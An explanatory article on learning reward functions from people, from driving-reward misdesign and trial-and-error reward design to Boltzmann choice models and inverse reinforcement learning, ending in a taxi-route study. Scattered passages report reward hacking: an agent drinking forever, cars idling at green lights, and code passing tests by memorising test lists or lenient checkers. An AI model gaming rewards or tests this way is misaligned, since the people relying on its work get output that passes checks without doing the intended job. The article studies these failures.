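# Learning reward functions from human teachers: the methods, the kinds of human data, and where they fail

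## Reward functions and the trouble with writing them by hand

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function is the rule that assigns a number to each state, action or whole behaviour. An engineer usually writes this rule by hand. In reward learning, the machine instead infers it from people's demonstrations, their preferences between two behaviours, their corrections, and other evidence of what they want.

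At each step the agent is in a state, such as a position in a room, and takes an action that leads to the next state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish, and the return is the sum of the rewards along it. Many algorithms discount later rewards by a factor gamma between 0 and 1, so the return is r0 + gamma · r1 + gamma² · r2 and so on. The agent searches for the policy with the highest expected return. States, actions and physics come with the environment, as Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, but somebody has to supply the reward.

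Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a rug in it. Route A takes 4 steps, 2 of them on the rug. Route B goes around the rug and takes 6 steps. The owner wants the robot to be quick and also to spare the rug, so the reward is minus the number of steps, minus c times the number of steps on the rug. Route A then earns −4 − 2c and route B earns −6, so the robot takes A if c is below 1 and B if c is above 1. This is a linear reward, r = w · phi, where phi lists the measured features of a behaviour and w lists their weights. Here the features are total steps and steps on the rug, their weights are −1 and −c, and only c is left to choose.

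The owner has probably never thought about that number. The right value even depends on the discount. If gamma is 0.9 and the rug cells are the second and third steps of route A, the robot switches from A to B at about w = 0.73 instead of 1. At w = 0.8, it would therefore avoid the rug with the discount but walk over it without the discount.

### What goes wrong in practice

Driving has far more than two features. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving. They reconstructed the reward in detail for 10 of them, mostly by writing to the authors, because only 1 of the 10 fully described its problem.

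At least 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping, which means extra reward for behaviour that usually goes along with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane. Shaping speeds up learning because the agent gets feedback long before it reaches a destination. It can also change which policy is optimal, unless the designer uses one of the few forms proven not to. A penalty on lane changes, for instance, counts against a car that moves over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the papers with shaping in detail, and none of the eight guaranteed that its shaping left the optimal policy unchanged.

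The most damaging test needs only arithmetic. Compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nine of the ten rewards allowed the calculation, and seven of them gave the crash the higher return. The other two failed a finer test. Every reward implies some crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. To take made-up figures, a reward of 1 per kilometre and −10 per crash breaks even at one crash every 10 kilometres. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than Knox and colleagues estimated for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17, and the strictest would have approved a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where road safety is the wrong standard.)

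A lenient crash penalty could be a deliberate aid to learning, since a realistic one might teach an untrained policy never to move. *DriveMind* (2025) offers some support for this worry. In its comparisons, rewards made only of penalties led to cars that barely moved, and a richer reward with large safety penalties gave comfortable but often over-cautious driving. Knox and colleagues answer that the designer can write down the true cost of a crash, start training with a smaller one, and raise it as the policy improves. That seems right, but it requires keeping the true reward separate from the training aid, and the surveyed authors mostly did not. All eight who described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still lists sparse or poorly shaped rewards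 as a pervasive limitation of the field.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied the effects of designing rewards by trial and error in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. Of the 24 practitioners they surveyed, 92% had used trial and error for their latest reward. Their test task is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and its true score is the number of time steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. A reward function for this task has only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

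The team trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by the true score that resulted. When they changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the rewards again, the two rankings hardly agreed. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the rankings for discounts of 0.99 and 0.8 had an agreement of 0.07, and those for two different learning rates had an agreement of 0.11. Changing the algorithm itself had a similar effect. One reward led to a total true score of 232,055 with one standard algorithm and 107 with another.

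In the second half of the study, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, worked on the same task for an hour. Of the 22 who tried several reward functions and ended with one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted, meaning that one of their earlier reward functions did clearly better than their final one under at least one of three standard algorithms. This figure should be read with some caution, because participants could earn a bonus based on how well their reward function performed with the algorithm they had chosen, which encouraged them to fit one to the other.

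The study also found that 53% of participants submitted a reward whose optimal policy was wrong in at least some layouts of the grid. Usually, they had scored how good each state looked and forgotten that the agent adds up rewards over time. One participant gave the middling state of being hungry but not thirsty a reward of 0.3, so the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever. An agent that does this has optimised its reward correctly, and DeepMind (2020) attributed such loopholes in general to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm.

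Booth and colleagues tested only one toy domain, so the percentages may not carry over to other tasks. But 97% of participants shaped the reward even though they had just four numbers to choose, the true score was known, and agents could learn from that score directly.

### Where a written reward is enough

Hand-written rewards can still work. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulated car with a simple reward that was little more than the share of the route completed, reduced for minor violations such as speeding. Any collision ended the episode. The comparison was a popular shaped reward, under which cars sometimes learned to wait at green lights because standing still at the next red one earned steady reward. Which reward did better depended on the scale of training. With small training batches, the shaped reward reached 34 on a standard driving score and the simple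 reward reached 21. With batches four times as large, the shaped reward fell to 2 and the simple one rose to 38. With 300 million samples, the simple reward reached 64.

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* that a driving reward covering only collisions, staying on the road and reaching the goal needed almost no tuning but left out comfort and lane-keeping. The resulting policy also tended to overfit to the traffic it had trained against.

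The case for written rewards is strongest in mathematics and code, where a program can often check whether an answer matches or software passes its tests. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits training on such automatic checks with the recent progress of reasoning models. When the check and the goal coincide, no model of human taste is necessary. But a sorting program can pass its tests by memorising the two lists they use, and *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) warns more generally that a checker which runs only visible tests can reward code that does not do the intended job. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* also reports experiments in training against deliberately damaged checkers. Across four of these, the loss in true reward grew 2.3 times as steeply with the checker's error when the checker was too lenient as when it was too strict. Checks on outcomes also do not test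 whether the model reached a right decision for the right reason.

A language model can now write the reward code for robots. The best-known early system is *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which gave GPT-4 a simulator's source code and a short description of the task. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate rewards, a reinforcement learning algorithm trained a policy on each, and the reward whose policy had the best task score was selected. GPT-4 then received the selected code with a summary of how each part of the reward had changed during training, and wrote 16 more candidates. This process ran for five rounds. The resulting rewards matched or beat those written by human experts on 24 of 29 tasks (83%).

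Eureka needs a task score, and on 20 of the tasks somebody had already supplied one that simply recorded success or failure. Eureka therefore turned a known measure of success into one that is easier to learn from, which is a narrower problem than finding out what people want. The score might miss the intent when a simulated humanoid learns to run, so for that task Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic summary with a person's written comments. A large majority of 20 users preferred the resulting gait, although it was a bit slower.

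Current systems run into the same limit when the goal is a style of movement. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) tests several reward-writing methods, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, on particular gaits. Eureka's method scored about 80% on a measure of correct footfall and steady movement for a four-legged robot's trot, but under 1% for a canter and under 2% for a sideways crab-crawl by a simulated four-legged "ant". The ROOT method adds a second model that watches videos of the trained robot, and keeps a record of every earlier attempt. It reached 87% on the trot, 71% on the canter and 48% on the crab-crawl. Removing the record cut its average over three hard gaits from 51% to 11%, and removing the videos as well cut it to 2%. Other methods did about as well or better on the canter and the crab-crawl, and each score comes from a single selected policy, so the ranking of methods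 is less certain than the difficulty of the gaits.

All this takes a lot of computation because every candidate needs its own training run, as *RF-Agent* (2026) acknowledges for both its own method and Eureka. It also still requires human work. In *ENPIRE* (2026), a coding agent wrote a camera-based reward for fastening a zip tie, but humans labelled the successes and failures in the few minutes of footage used to test it.

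So a written reward is enough when a program can check success and the check is hard to satisfy in the wrong way. Code from a language model is enough when there is also a trustworthy score, or a reliable observer, to choose between candidates. For how much a rug cell matters there is neither, and the information has to come from the owner. (The owner's own attempt at a reward can serve as evidence too, an idea from *Inverse Reward Design* (2017).)

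### Copying actions, fitting preferences and learning a reward

A robot can learn from people without a reward function. The simplest way is behaviour cloning, which treats demonstrations as examples of the right action in each state and trains a policy to reproduce them, with no trial and error. But small mistakes compound, because one wrong step puts the robot in a state that no demonstration covers, where its next action is likely to be worse.

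Cloning also leaves out the reason for the action. Say the true w is 1.5 and the owner always takes route B, the way around the rug. If someone moves the furniture so that the way around takes 10 steps, a robot that has copied the owner's turns will still go around, if its policy works at all. A robot that has learned the reward compares −4 − 3 = −7 for the rug with −10 for the detour, and crosses the rug, as the owner would. The reward still applies because it scores outcomes, so the robot can work out again which actions lead to good ones. This depends on the features still mattering in the same way and on the learner having the right weight. Seeing the owner take route B shows only that w is above 1, and if w were 4, the long detour would be correct.

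*Learning Rewards*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, gives some evidence for the practical advantage of learning a reward. With 50 demonstrations of a robot task, direct imitation succeeded 26% of the time. A policy trained by reinforcement learning, using a reward from a classifier of successful end states, succeeded 62% of the time. Reinforcement learning also let the robot practise, so the gap reflects both the reward and the practice.

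Another method, direct preference optimization, fits the policy directly to people's preferences without a separate reward model. Now common for language models, it starts from a reference model and pairs of answers in which a person preferred one. It defines the reward of an answer as lambda · log(p / p_ref), where p is the probability the new model gives the answer, p_ref is the reference model's probability, and lambda is a positive constant. Training adjusts the new model so that preferred answers get higher rewards than rejected ones. If lambda is 1, and the preferred answer's probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.4 while the rejected one's has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1, the formula predicts that a person picks the preferred answer with probability 0.8.

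The policy therefore still contains a reward. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) notes that this implicit reward model and an ordinary one can share the same data, loss function and starting model, and differ only in how they compute the reward. The direct method saves a training stage, but Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) proved in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that its objective has drawbacks, including how poorly it keeps the new model close to the reference. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a separate reward model lets engineers test the reward on its own and lets the agent keep practising on behaviour that nobody has labelled. That is a good reason to use one for a robot that will work in unfamiliar rooms, although an agent that trains hard against a learned reward may exploit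 its errors.

Whatever the method, it matters who decides which data to collect. Recordings of people going about their business are passive data, because the learner does not choose what they show. A hundred recordings of the owner taking route B still show only that w is above 1. A learner that can ask questions can narrow the range further. It can ask the owner to choose between the 4-step route over the rug and a 10-step detour, and the answer shows whether w is above or below 3. If the owner picks the rug, the learner can next offer an 8-step detour, which splits the remaining range at 2. Kaufmann and colleagues add that answering such questions is much easier than giving a demonstration and does not require the teacher to be good at the task. However, someone has to be there to answer.

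## Reading human behaviour as a choice between options

An owner reveals something about w, the weight on rug steps, by walking around the rug, answering a question about two routes, or switching the robot off just before it reaches the rug. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed interpreting all such evidence in the same way, by treating whatever the teacher does as a choice and assuming that the choice is roughly the best available under the reward the teacher has in mind.

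The recipe needs an option set C, which contains everything the teacher could have done, and a grounding, psi, which translates each option into robot trajectories. The grounding is needed because a reward function scores trajectories, not button presses or sentences. For example, pressing the off switch translates into the robot's path so far, followed by standing still, and leaving the switch alone translates into the whole planned path. If an option fits many trajectories, as the instruction "avoid the rug" does, its reward is their average reward.

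Finally, the teacher is assumed to be Boltzmann-rational, so the probability of choosing option c under reward r is

P(c | r) = exp(beta · r(psi(c))) / [sum over every c' in C of exp(beta · r(psi(c')))].

The rationality coefficient beta measures how reliably the teacher picks the better option. When beta is zero, the teacher chooses at random, and when it is very high, the teacher almost always picks the best option. The robot starts with a prior P(r), its degree of belief in each candidate reward r. After observing the teacher's choice c, it updates this belief by Bayes' rule, so P(r | c) is proportional to P(c | r) · P(r).

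Jeon and colleagues expressed nine kinds of data from earlier research as choices between options. They had to alter the original method slightly for a few of them, including the off switch, and they do not expect every kind of feedback to fit this form.

### The rug again

Say the robot considers w = 0, w = 1 and w = 3 equally likely, and sees the owner choose between route A, with reward −4 − 2w, and route B, with reward −6. The formula for the chance of B reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(beta · (2 − 2w))). With beta = 1, this chance is 0.12 if w is 0, 0.50 if w is 1 and 0.98 if w is 3. The owner takes route B. Dividing each number by their sum, 1.60, gives the robot's new beliefs: 0.07, 0.31 and 0.61. Other values of beta give other beliefs after the same observation:

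| beta | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| very large | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

So beta sets how much one choice counts as evidence. With beta = 0.2, an owner who did not care about the rug at all would still take the long way 40% of the time, so seeing it once is weak evidence against w = 0. When beta is very large, the choice amounts to the inequalities r(psi(c)) ≥ r(psi(c')) for every c' in C. Here that means −6 ≥ −4 − 2w, or w ≥ 1, which rules out w = 0. w = 1 remains possible but gets half the weight of w = 3, because the two routes tie at w = 1 and the owner would take B only half the time.

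Assuming a high beta is risky when the teacher makes a mistake. Suppose w is really 0 and the owner went around the rug while looking at a phone. With beta = 1, the robot still assigns a 7% probability to w = 0, but with beta = 5 it assigns only about 0.003%. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) proved more generally that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed beta rises. In their simulations, underestimating beta did less harm than overestimating it, so they recommend choosing a lower value when in doubt.

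Measuring beta is better still. Ghosal and colleagues told people which reward to pursue, watched how well they pursued it, and fitted beta separately for each kind of feedback. In their test with seven users, the controls for giving demonstrations were deliberately hard to use precisely. The fitted beta worked better than the usual default of 1 for demonstrations, but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Seven users is a very small sample, but there is little reason to default to 1 anyway, because only the product of beta and the reward enters the formula, so the meaning of a beta of 1 changes with the units of reward.

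### Where the rule comes from

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. If so, each option has a positive value v, and the chance of choosing it is v divided by the sum of all the values. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) show that the Boltzmann rule follows if v is an exponential function of the reward. Luce's axiom does not require the exponential, but a practical reason to use it is that the odds between two options then depend only on the difference in their rewards.

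Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential from a different starting point. Their teacher "satisfices", the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for an option that is good enough. On average, the teacher's choice falls short of the best reward by epsilon. Many probability distributions meet that condition. Under the principle of maximum entropy, we choose the most spread-out one, since any other would build in unjustified assumptions. Maximising the entropy, −(sum of p · log p), with the average reward held fixed gives log p = beta · r + constant, which is the Boltzmann rule. Beta is the multiplier that enforces the condition, and it falls as epsilon rises.

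This lets us interpret beta in terms of the reward the owner loses on average. If w is 3, the owner loses 4 units of reward by choosing the rug. With beta = 1, the owner makes that mistake 1.8% of the time and loses 0.07 units on average. With beta = 0.2, the average loss is 1.24 units, compared with 2 for choosing at random. But the derivation fixes epsilon, while the robot's inference fixes beta, and these are different assumptions. If the owner's average loss is 0.07 units whatever the value of w, then beta is 1 when w is 3 but about 1.6 when w is 0. The argument therefore supports using a rule of this form for each candidate reward, but it doesn't justify using the same beta for all of them.

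*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists further justifications, as well as a rival family, random-utility models, which are common in marketing research. These models add random noise to the value of each option, and the person picks whichever then looks best. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, for a choice between two options, Gumbel-distributed noise gives the Boltzmann rule again.

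### The trouble with near-duplicates

Luce's axiom has a well-known problem with near-identical options. If w is 1, the owner is indifferent between A and B and takes each half the time. But if we count ten ways around the rug, each 6 steps long and a few centimetres from the next, the rule gives all eleven routes the same probability. The chance of crossing the rug then drops from 1/2 to 1/11, although nothing about the owner has changed. In terms of random utility, the rule gives every route independent noise, when near-identical routes should share most of it.

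The robot's inferences also get worse. With beta = 1 and ten ways around, seeing the owner take one of them moves the beliefs only to 0.23, 0.37 and 0.40, about as little as a beta of 0.2 did before. Seeing the owner cross the rug now moves the beliefs too much, raising the belief in w = 0 to 0.82, compared with 0.63 when there was only one way around. Bobu and colleagues point out that, in general, a robot using this rule learns too little from behaviour that has many similar alternatives and too much from behaviour that has few. This matters for robots because trajectories are continuous, so almost every one has many similar alternatives.

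They also tested this problem by asking people to choose a path around an obstacle on a grid. With one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. A second group saw the same left path and three similar ones on the right. In that group 41% went left, while the Boltzmann rule predicted 23%. The second group had only 37 people, but that was enough to reject the Boltzmann prediction.

Earlier fixes group similar options together, or model the person as choosing an attribute first and then an option that has it. Bobu and colleagues' rule, LESS, divides each option's exp(reward) by a measure of how many similar options there are. Ten identical ways around the rug then count as one, and the chance of crossing returns to 1/2. LESS predicted 47.5% for the second group, and the observed data did not differ significantly from that prediction.

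LESS only partly fixes the problem, because it measures similarity by the robot's features. If the only features are total steps and steps on the rug, a 6-step route to the left of the rug and a 6-step route to the right count as identical, though the owner may see them as two distinct options. LESS also had mixed results in a test with a robot arm, where the robot could compare a demonstration only with a random sample of other movements. With one demonstration and a small sample, LESS usually gave more consistent answers from sample to sample than the Boltzmann rule did, but when the team pooled the demonstrations of all 12 participants, the Boltzmann rule was more consistent.

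Language models have a version of this problem even though annotators usually compare just two answers at a time. If everyone shares one reward and the rule holds, enough comparisons will recover it, even if some answers are duplicates. When people disagree, fitting a single reward ranks the answers by their average win rate against the other answers in the data, so the ranking depends on which answers are included. Suppose X beats both Y and Z 60% of the time, and Y beats Z 75% of the time. X ranks first, with an average of 60% to Y's 57.5%. If a paraphrase of Z is added, Y's average rises to 63% and Y ranks first, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

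Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that the standard method is sensitive to near-copies of answers, and that giving less weight to answers that closely resemble many others removes this sensitivity. In their case study, which used language models as annotators on a single prompt, adding near-copies changed the reward learned by the standard method much more than the reward learned by the weighted one. Halpern and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models produce more fluent paraphrases.

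### Options that nobody listed

In a comparison, the option set is explicit because the teacher sees both trajectories. In a demonstration, the robot observes only what the teacher did and has to guess what else the teacher could have done. This implicit set can be enormous, and because the teacher searches it, one demonstration can provide a lot of information. But the robot's guess may be wrong. Suppose the owner crosses the rug because a chair blocks the way around. The crossing then provides no evidence about w, but a robot that doesn't account for the chair lowers the probability it assigns to w = 3 from 0.33 to 0.01 (with beta = 1).

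Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, simulated such errors in small grids with lava. In most cases the robot's behaviour did not get worse. The losses were concentrated in cases where the robot wrongly assumed that the teacher could choose the best option, and the teacher also had options missing from the robot's set. The average loss in these cases was 2.06 units of true reward, against 0.23 when the robot's set contained all of the teacher's options. In one example, the teacher picked the less bad of two poor routes, but it was the worst route in the robot's set, so the robot inferred that the teacher liked lava and long routes.

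Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large option set to avoid this worst case. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend a small one. Their example is a person with limited control of a joystick who cannot avoid spilling most of a cup of coffee. If the robot assumes the person could have kept the cup upright, it infers that they meant to spill the coffee. For a perfectly rational teacher, they prove that too large a set can make the robot certain of the wrong reward, while with too small a set the robot at worst learns nothing. Their robot therefore compares each demonstration only with noisier or simpler versions of that demonstration.

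I would not treat either piece of advice as general.

It is better to err towards a large set of options when the teacher was able to show the best behaviour, as a skilled teacher with good controls can, and towards a small set otherwise, as with the person using the joystick. Waiting for teachers to reveal their limits takes too long, because people who are trying to teach seldom show their worst behaviour. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that a teacher with a beta of 5 and two possible demonstrations, one good and one bad, has at most a 29% chance of showing the bad one in 50 attempts.

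### Adding up different kinds of evidence

Because every kind of data gets a likelihood of the same form, combining them is simple. If the observations are independent once the reward is known, their likelihoods multiply:

P(c1, ..., cn | r) = P(c1 | r) · P(c2 | r) · ... · P(cn | r),

where each factor has its own option set, grounding and beta. Suppose the owner walks around the rug and later, asked to compare the route over the rug with an 8-step detour, prefers the rug. With beta = 1 for both, the walk favours a high w, the answer favours a low one, and together they give beliefs of 0.17, 0.65 and 0.17. If comparisons deserve a beta of 2, the belief in w = 3 falls to 0.03.

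Systems with neural reward models often simplify this approach. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six kinds of feedback and used the choice rule for comparisons and corrections. For demonstrations, they replaced the huge set of options with a single comparison against random behaviour, and they fitted ratings by squared error. They combined the kinds of feedback with an ensemble of separate reward models instead of a single product of likelihoods.

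Treating each choice as independent is a strong assumption, and it fails when people act out of habit. Under the Boltzmann rule with beta = 1, ten walks around the rug raise the belief in w = 3 above 0.99, because an owner with w = 1 would have crossed the rug about half the time. But if the owner decided once and then kept to the same route out of habit, the ten walks are closer to one observation than to ten, and the belief should be closer to 0.61.

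Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a commuter who takes a longer route to work four days in a row. The ordinary rule still confidently predicts the shorter route on the fifth day. They apply the exponential to whole policies instead of single trajectories, so that earlier choices help to predict later ones. This predicted people's moves in a cooperative cooking game far better than the ordinary rule did. But they took the reward as known, so they did not test whether the method improves reward inference.

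Corrections can depend on one another even within a single task. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, had nine people redirect two robot arms that were carrying a bag of groceries. People could push only one arm at a time, so the first push squeezed or stretched the bag until a second push restored it. The first push alone suggests that the shape of the bag does not matter. Treating the pushes as independent identified the right reward out of three candidates 31% of the time, no better than guessing. Modelling the sequence raised this to 82%.

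The product also leaves out information when the teacher can choose which kind of feedback to give. An owner who hits the off switch when a gentle push was possible has shown that no push would have been good enough. Jeon and colleagues model the choice between kinds of feedback as an extra choice with its own beta. In their simulations, including it made the learned reward more accurate when the teacher picked the kind of feedback with care, but less accurate when the teacher picked it at random.

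## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Most methods for learning a reward from demonstrations are older than the general recipe for interpreting behaviour as a choice. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour, began with the simpler question of which rewards make an observed policy exactly optimal (Ng and Russell, 2000, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*).

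Write the reward as a list R with one number for each state, and suppose the teacher always takes action a1. (Relabelling the actions in each state makes this true of any fixed policy.) The matrix P_a holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action a. The value V of a state is the return the teacher can expect from there, so V = R + gamma · P_a1 · V. Solving for V gives V = (I − gamma · P_a1)⁻¹ R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if no other action leads to better next states on average, which means that P_a1 · V is at least P_a · V in every state, as Oh shows in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides. Substituting V gives the condition

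(P_a1 − P_a)(I − gamma · P_a1)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies this condition. All behaviour is equally good under that reward, so it is as consistent with spinning on the spot as with the owner's walk around the rug.

To avoid such useless answers, Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, which a linear program can find efficiently. In the rug example, route B is optimal if w ≥ 1, and its margin over route A is 2w − 2, so the program returns the largest w allowed. A penalty on large weights doesn't help much, because the program still returns the maximum if the penalty is below 2 per unit of w, and returns w = 1, where the two routes tie, if it is above 2. The owner's walk doesn't affect which of these values the program returns.

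### Matching feature totals

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives a way to perform as well as the teacher without knowing the teacher's reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights w, a policy's expected return is w · mu, where mu lists the policy's expected discounted feature totals. If the distance between two policies' mu vectors is at most epsilon, their expected returns therefore differ by at most epsilon for any weight vector of length at most 1.

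Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the teacher beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy on those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats until the widest margin is below epsilon. A person can then pick a good policy from the collection, or the agent can draw one at random before each run, with probabilities chosen to bring the average feature totals close to the teacher's.

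Suppose the owner crosses the rug on half of all days, averaging 5 steps and 1 rug cell. A robot that tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to cross matches those averages. So does a robot that always takes a 5-step path across one corner of the rug, if the room has such a path. Under any reward that is linear in these two features, both robots earn the same average reward as the owner. They behave differently, but nothing in the method favours either.

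To test the algorithm on driving, one of the two researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately bad. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style, and a person then chose a policy by inspection. When driving politely, the researcher spent 60% of the time in the right lane and had no collisions. The learned policy also spent 60% of the time there and had almost no collisions. When trying to hit other cars, the researcher was in collision 12% of the time, compared with 13% for the learned policy. Their lane use matched less closely in this style, with the researcher spending 47% of the time in the middle lane and the policy only 32%.

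Two minutes is far less data than the theory requires. With the 15 features used here, Abbeel and Ng's bound requires about 19,000 demonstrations to come within 10% of the largest possible return with 95% confidence. The bound is a worst case, and the driving test suggests that it is very pessimistic.

The learned weights are less reliable than the policies. One driving style was to stay in the middle lane and ignore all other cars. The policy copied this style well, but the weights included a small positive reward for collisions (0.009, compared with 0.81 for the middle lane). A planner that reused this reward on another road would be slightly rewarded for hitting cars. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their method may never recover the true reward. This limits the use of the learned reward in new surroundings, although such use was one of the main reasons to learn a reward.

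### Keeping a distribution over rewards

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) keeps a probability for each possible reward instead of selecting one. It applies the Boltzmann rule to single actions, so in state s the teacher takes action a with probability proportional to exp(beta · Q(s, a)), where Q is the return from taking a and acting optimally afterwards. The probability of each reward given the demonstrations then follows from Bayes' rule, as before.

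The prior encodes assumptions about the task. If only a few states matter, a prior that puts most rewards near zero is sensible. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with one such prior and a complete and optimal policy to learn from, the most probable reward is the one Ng and Russell's algorithm returns. Ng and Russell's rule for choosing among rewards therefore amounts to assuming that prior.

Acting on the most probable reward can lead to a worse choice than acting on the average reward. After one walk around the rug, the probabilities of w = 0, 1 and 3 were 0.07, 0.31 and 0.61, so the average w was 2.15. Suppose the robot now has to choose between crossing the rug and taking a 9-step detour. If w = 3, crossing has a penalty of 10 and the detour is better, but with the average w the penalty is 8.3 and crossing is better. Ramachandran and Amir prove that planning with the average reward minimises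 the expected loss, so the robot should cross, even though w = 3 is the most probable value.

Averaging over possible reward functions is difficult when there are many states. The PolicyWalk algorithm takes a random walk through these functions, spending more time where the probability is higher, and averages the ones it visits. Each step can change the optimal policy and force the algorithm to plan again. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces this computation by walking through Q-values instead and calculating the reward from them, which is much easier than calculating Q-values from a reward. This method scales better than PolicyWalk and handles continuous states.

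In tests on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian method came closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's algorithm. But the teachers were simulated agents. Some were stopped before they had fully learned the task, and others could plan only a limited number of steps ahead, so their errors may be quite different from those of human teachers.

### One step of maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, returned to feature totals and asked which behaviour to choose when many kinds match. They took the probability distribution over whole trajectories that has the right expected features and is otherwise as spread out as possible. As in the derivation of the Boltzmann rule, the answer is exponential:

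P(trajectory) = exp(w · phi) / Z,

where phi now stands for the feature totals along the trajectory, and Z is the sum of exp(w · phi) over all trajectories. The best weights are those that make the demonstrations most probable. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to each weight is simply the demonstrated total of that feature minus the total the model expects. If the teacher shows more of a feature than the model predicts, its weight goes up.

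Take beta = 1, start from w = 0, and suppose the owner demonstrates route B once. The model expects the owner to cross the rug with probability 0.88, so it expects 0.88 · 2 = 1.76 rug cells, and the demonstration has none. Because w is a cost, it rises by expected minus demonstrated. A step of size 1 therefore raises w to 1.76, and the expected number of rug cells falls to 0.36. Further steps continue in the same direction:

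| Steps taken | w | Chance of crossing | Expected rug cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 1.76 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 6.3 | 0.00002 | 0.00005 |

The weight w keeps growing without limit, though more and more slowly. The owner stepped on no rug cells, but the model gives every route some probability, so its expected number of rug cells is always above zero, and raising w always makes the demonstration slightly more probable. If the owner had crossed the rug once in ten walks, the demonstrated average would be 0.2 rug cells and w would stop at 2.10.

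A prior or a penalty also stops the weight from growing, but that choice then largely determines the answer. With a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, one demonstration gives w = 1 if the standard deviation is 1, and about 2 if it is 3. Ziebart and colleagues used an algorithm that acts much like a penalty proportional to the size of each weight. This is justified because an average over a few demonstrations is only an estimate, so the model should match it only approximately. A penalty of 0.2 per unit of w stops the rug weight at 2.10, the same value that one crossing in ten demonstrations would give.

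This calculation also assumes that each step has a weight of −1. If the robot has to learn that weight too, it compares the 6 demonstrated steps with the 4.24 it expected and moves the weight from −1 to +0.76. It would then infer that the owner enjoys walking. One demonstration cannot show whether the owner wants to avoid the rug or enjoys walking, because the route that avoids the rug is also longer.

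Real problems have too many trajectories to list, so Ziebart and colleagues calculate the expected features in two passes. A backward pass from the destination computes how likely each action is in each state, and a forward pass adds up the expected visits to each state. Their formula is exact only if each action has one possible outcome in each state. A later version, maximum causal entropy, handles random outcomes correctly by working one step at a time. In the notation of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), it replaces the value of the best action with V(s) = (1/beta) · log(sum over a of exp(beta · Q(s, a))). At a fork between routes with values −4 and −6, with beta = 1, this gives −3.87, slightly above the better route's value because the second route adds to the sum.

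### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments. The team described each route with 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. They split the records into about 13,000 trips, dropped roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, and trained on a fifth of the rest, leaving 7,403 trips for testing. A model had to predict the route of each test trip from its start and end.

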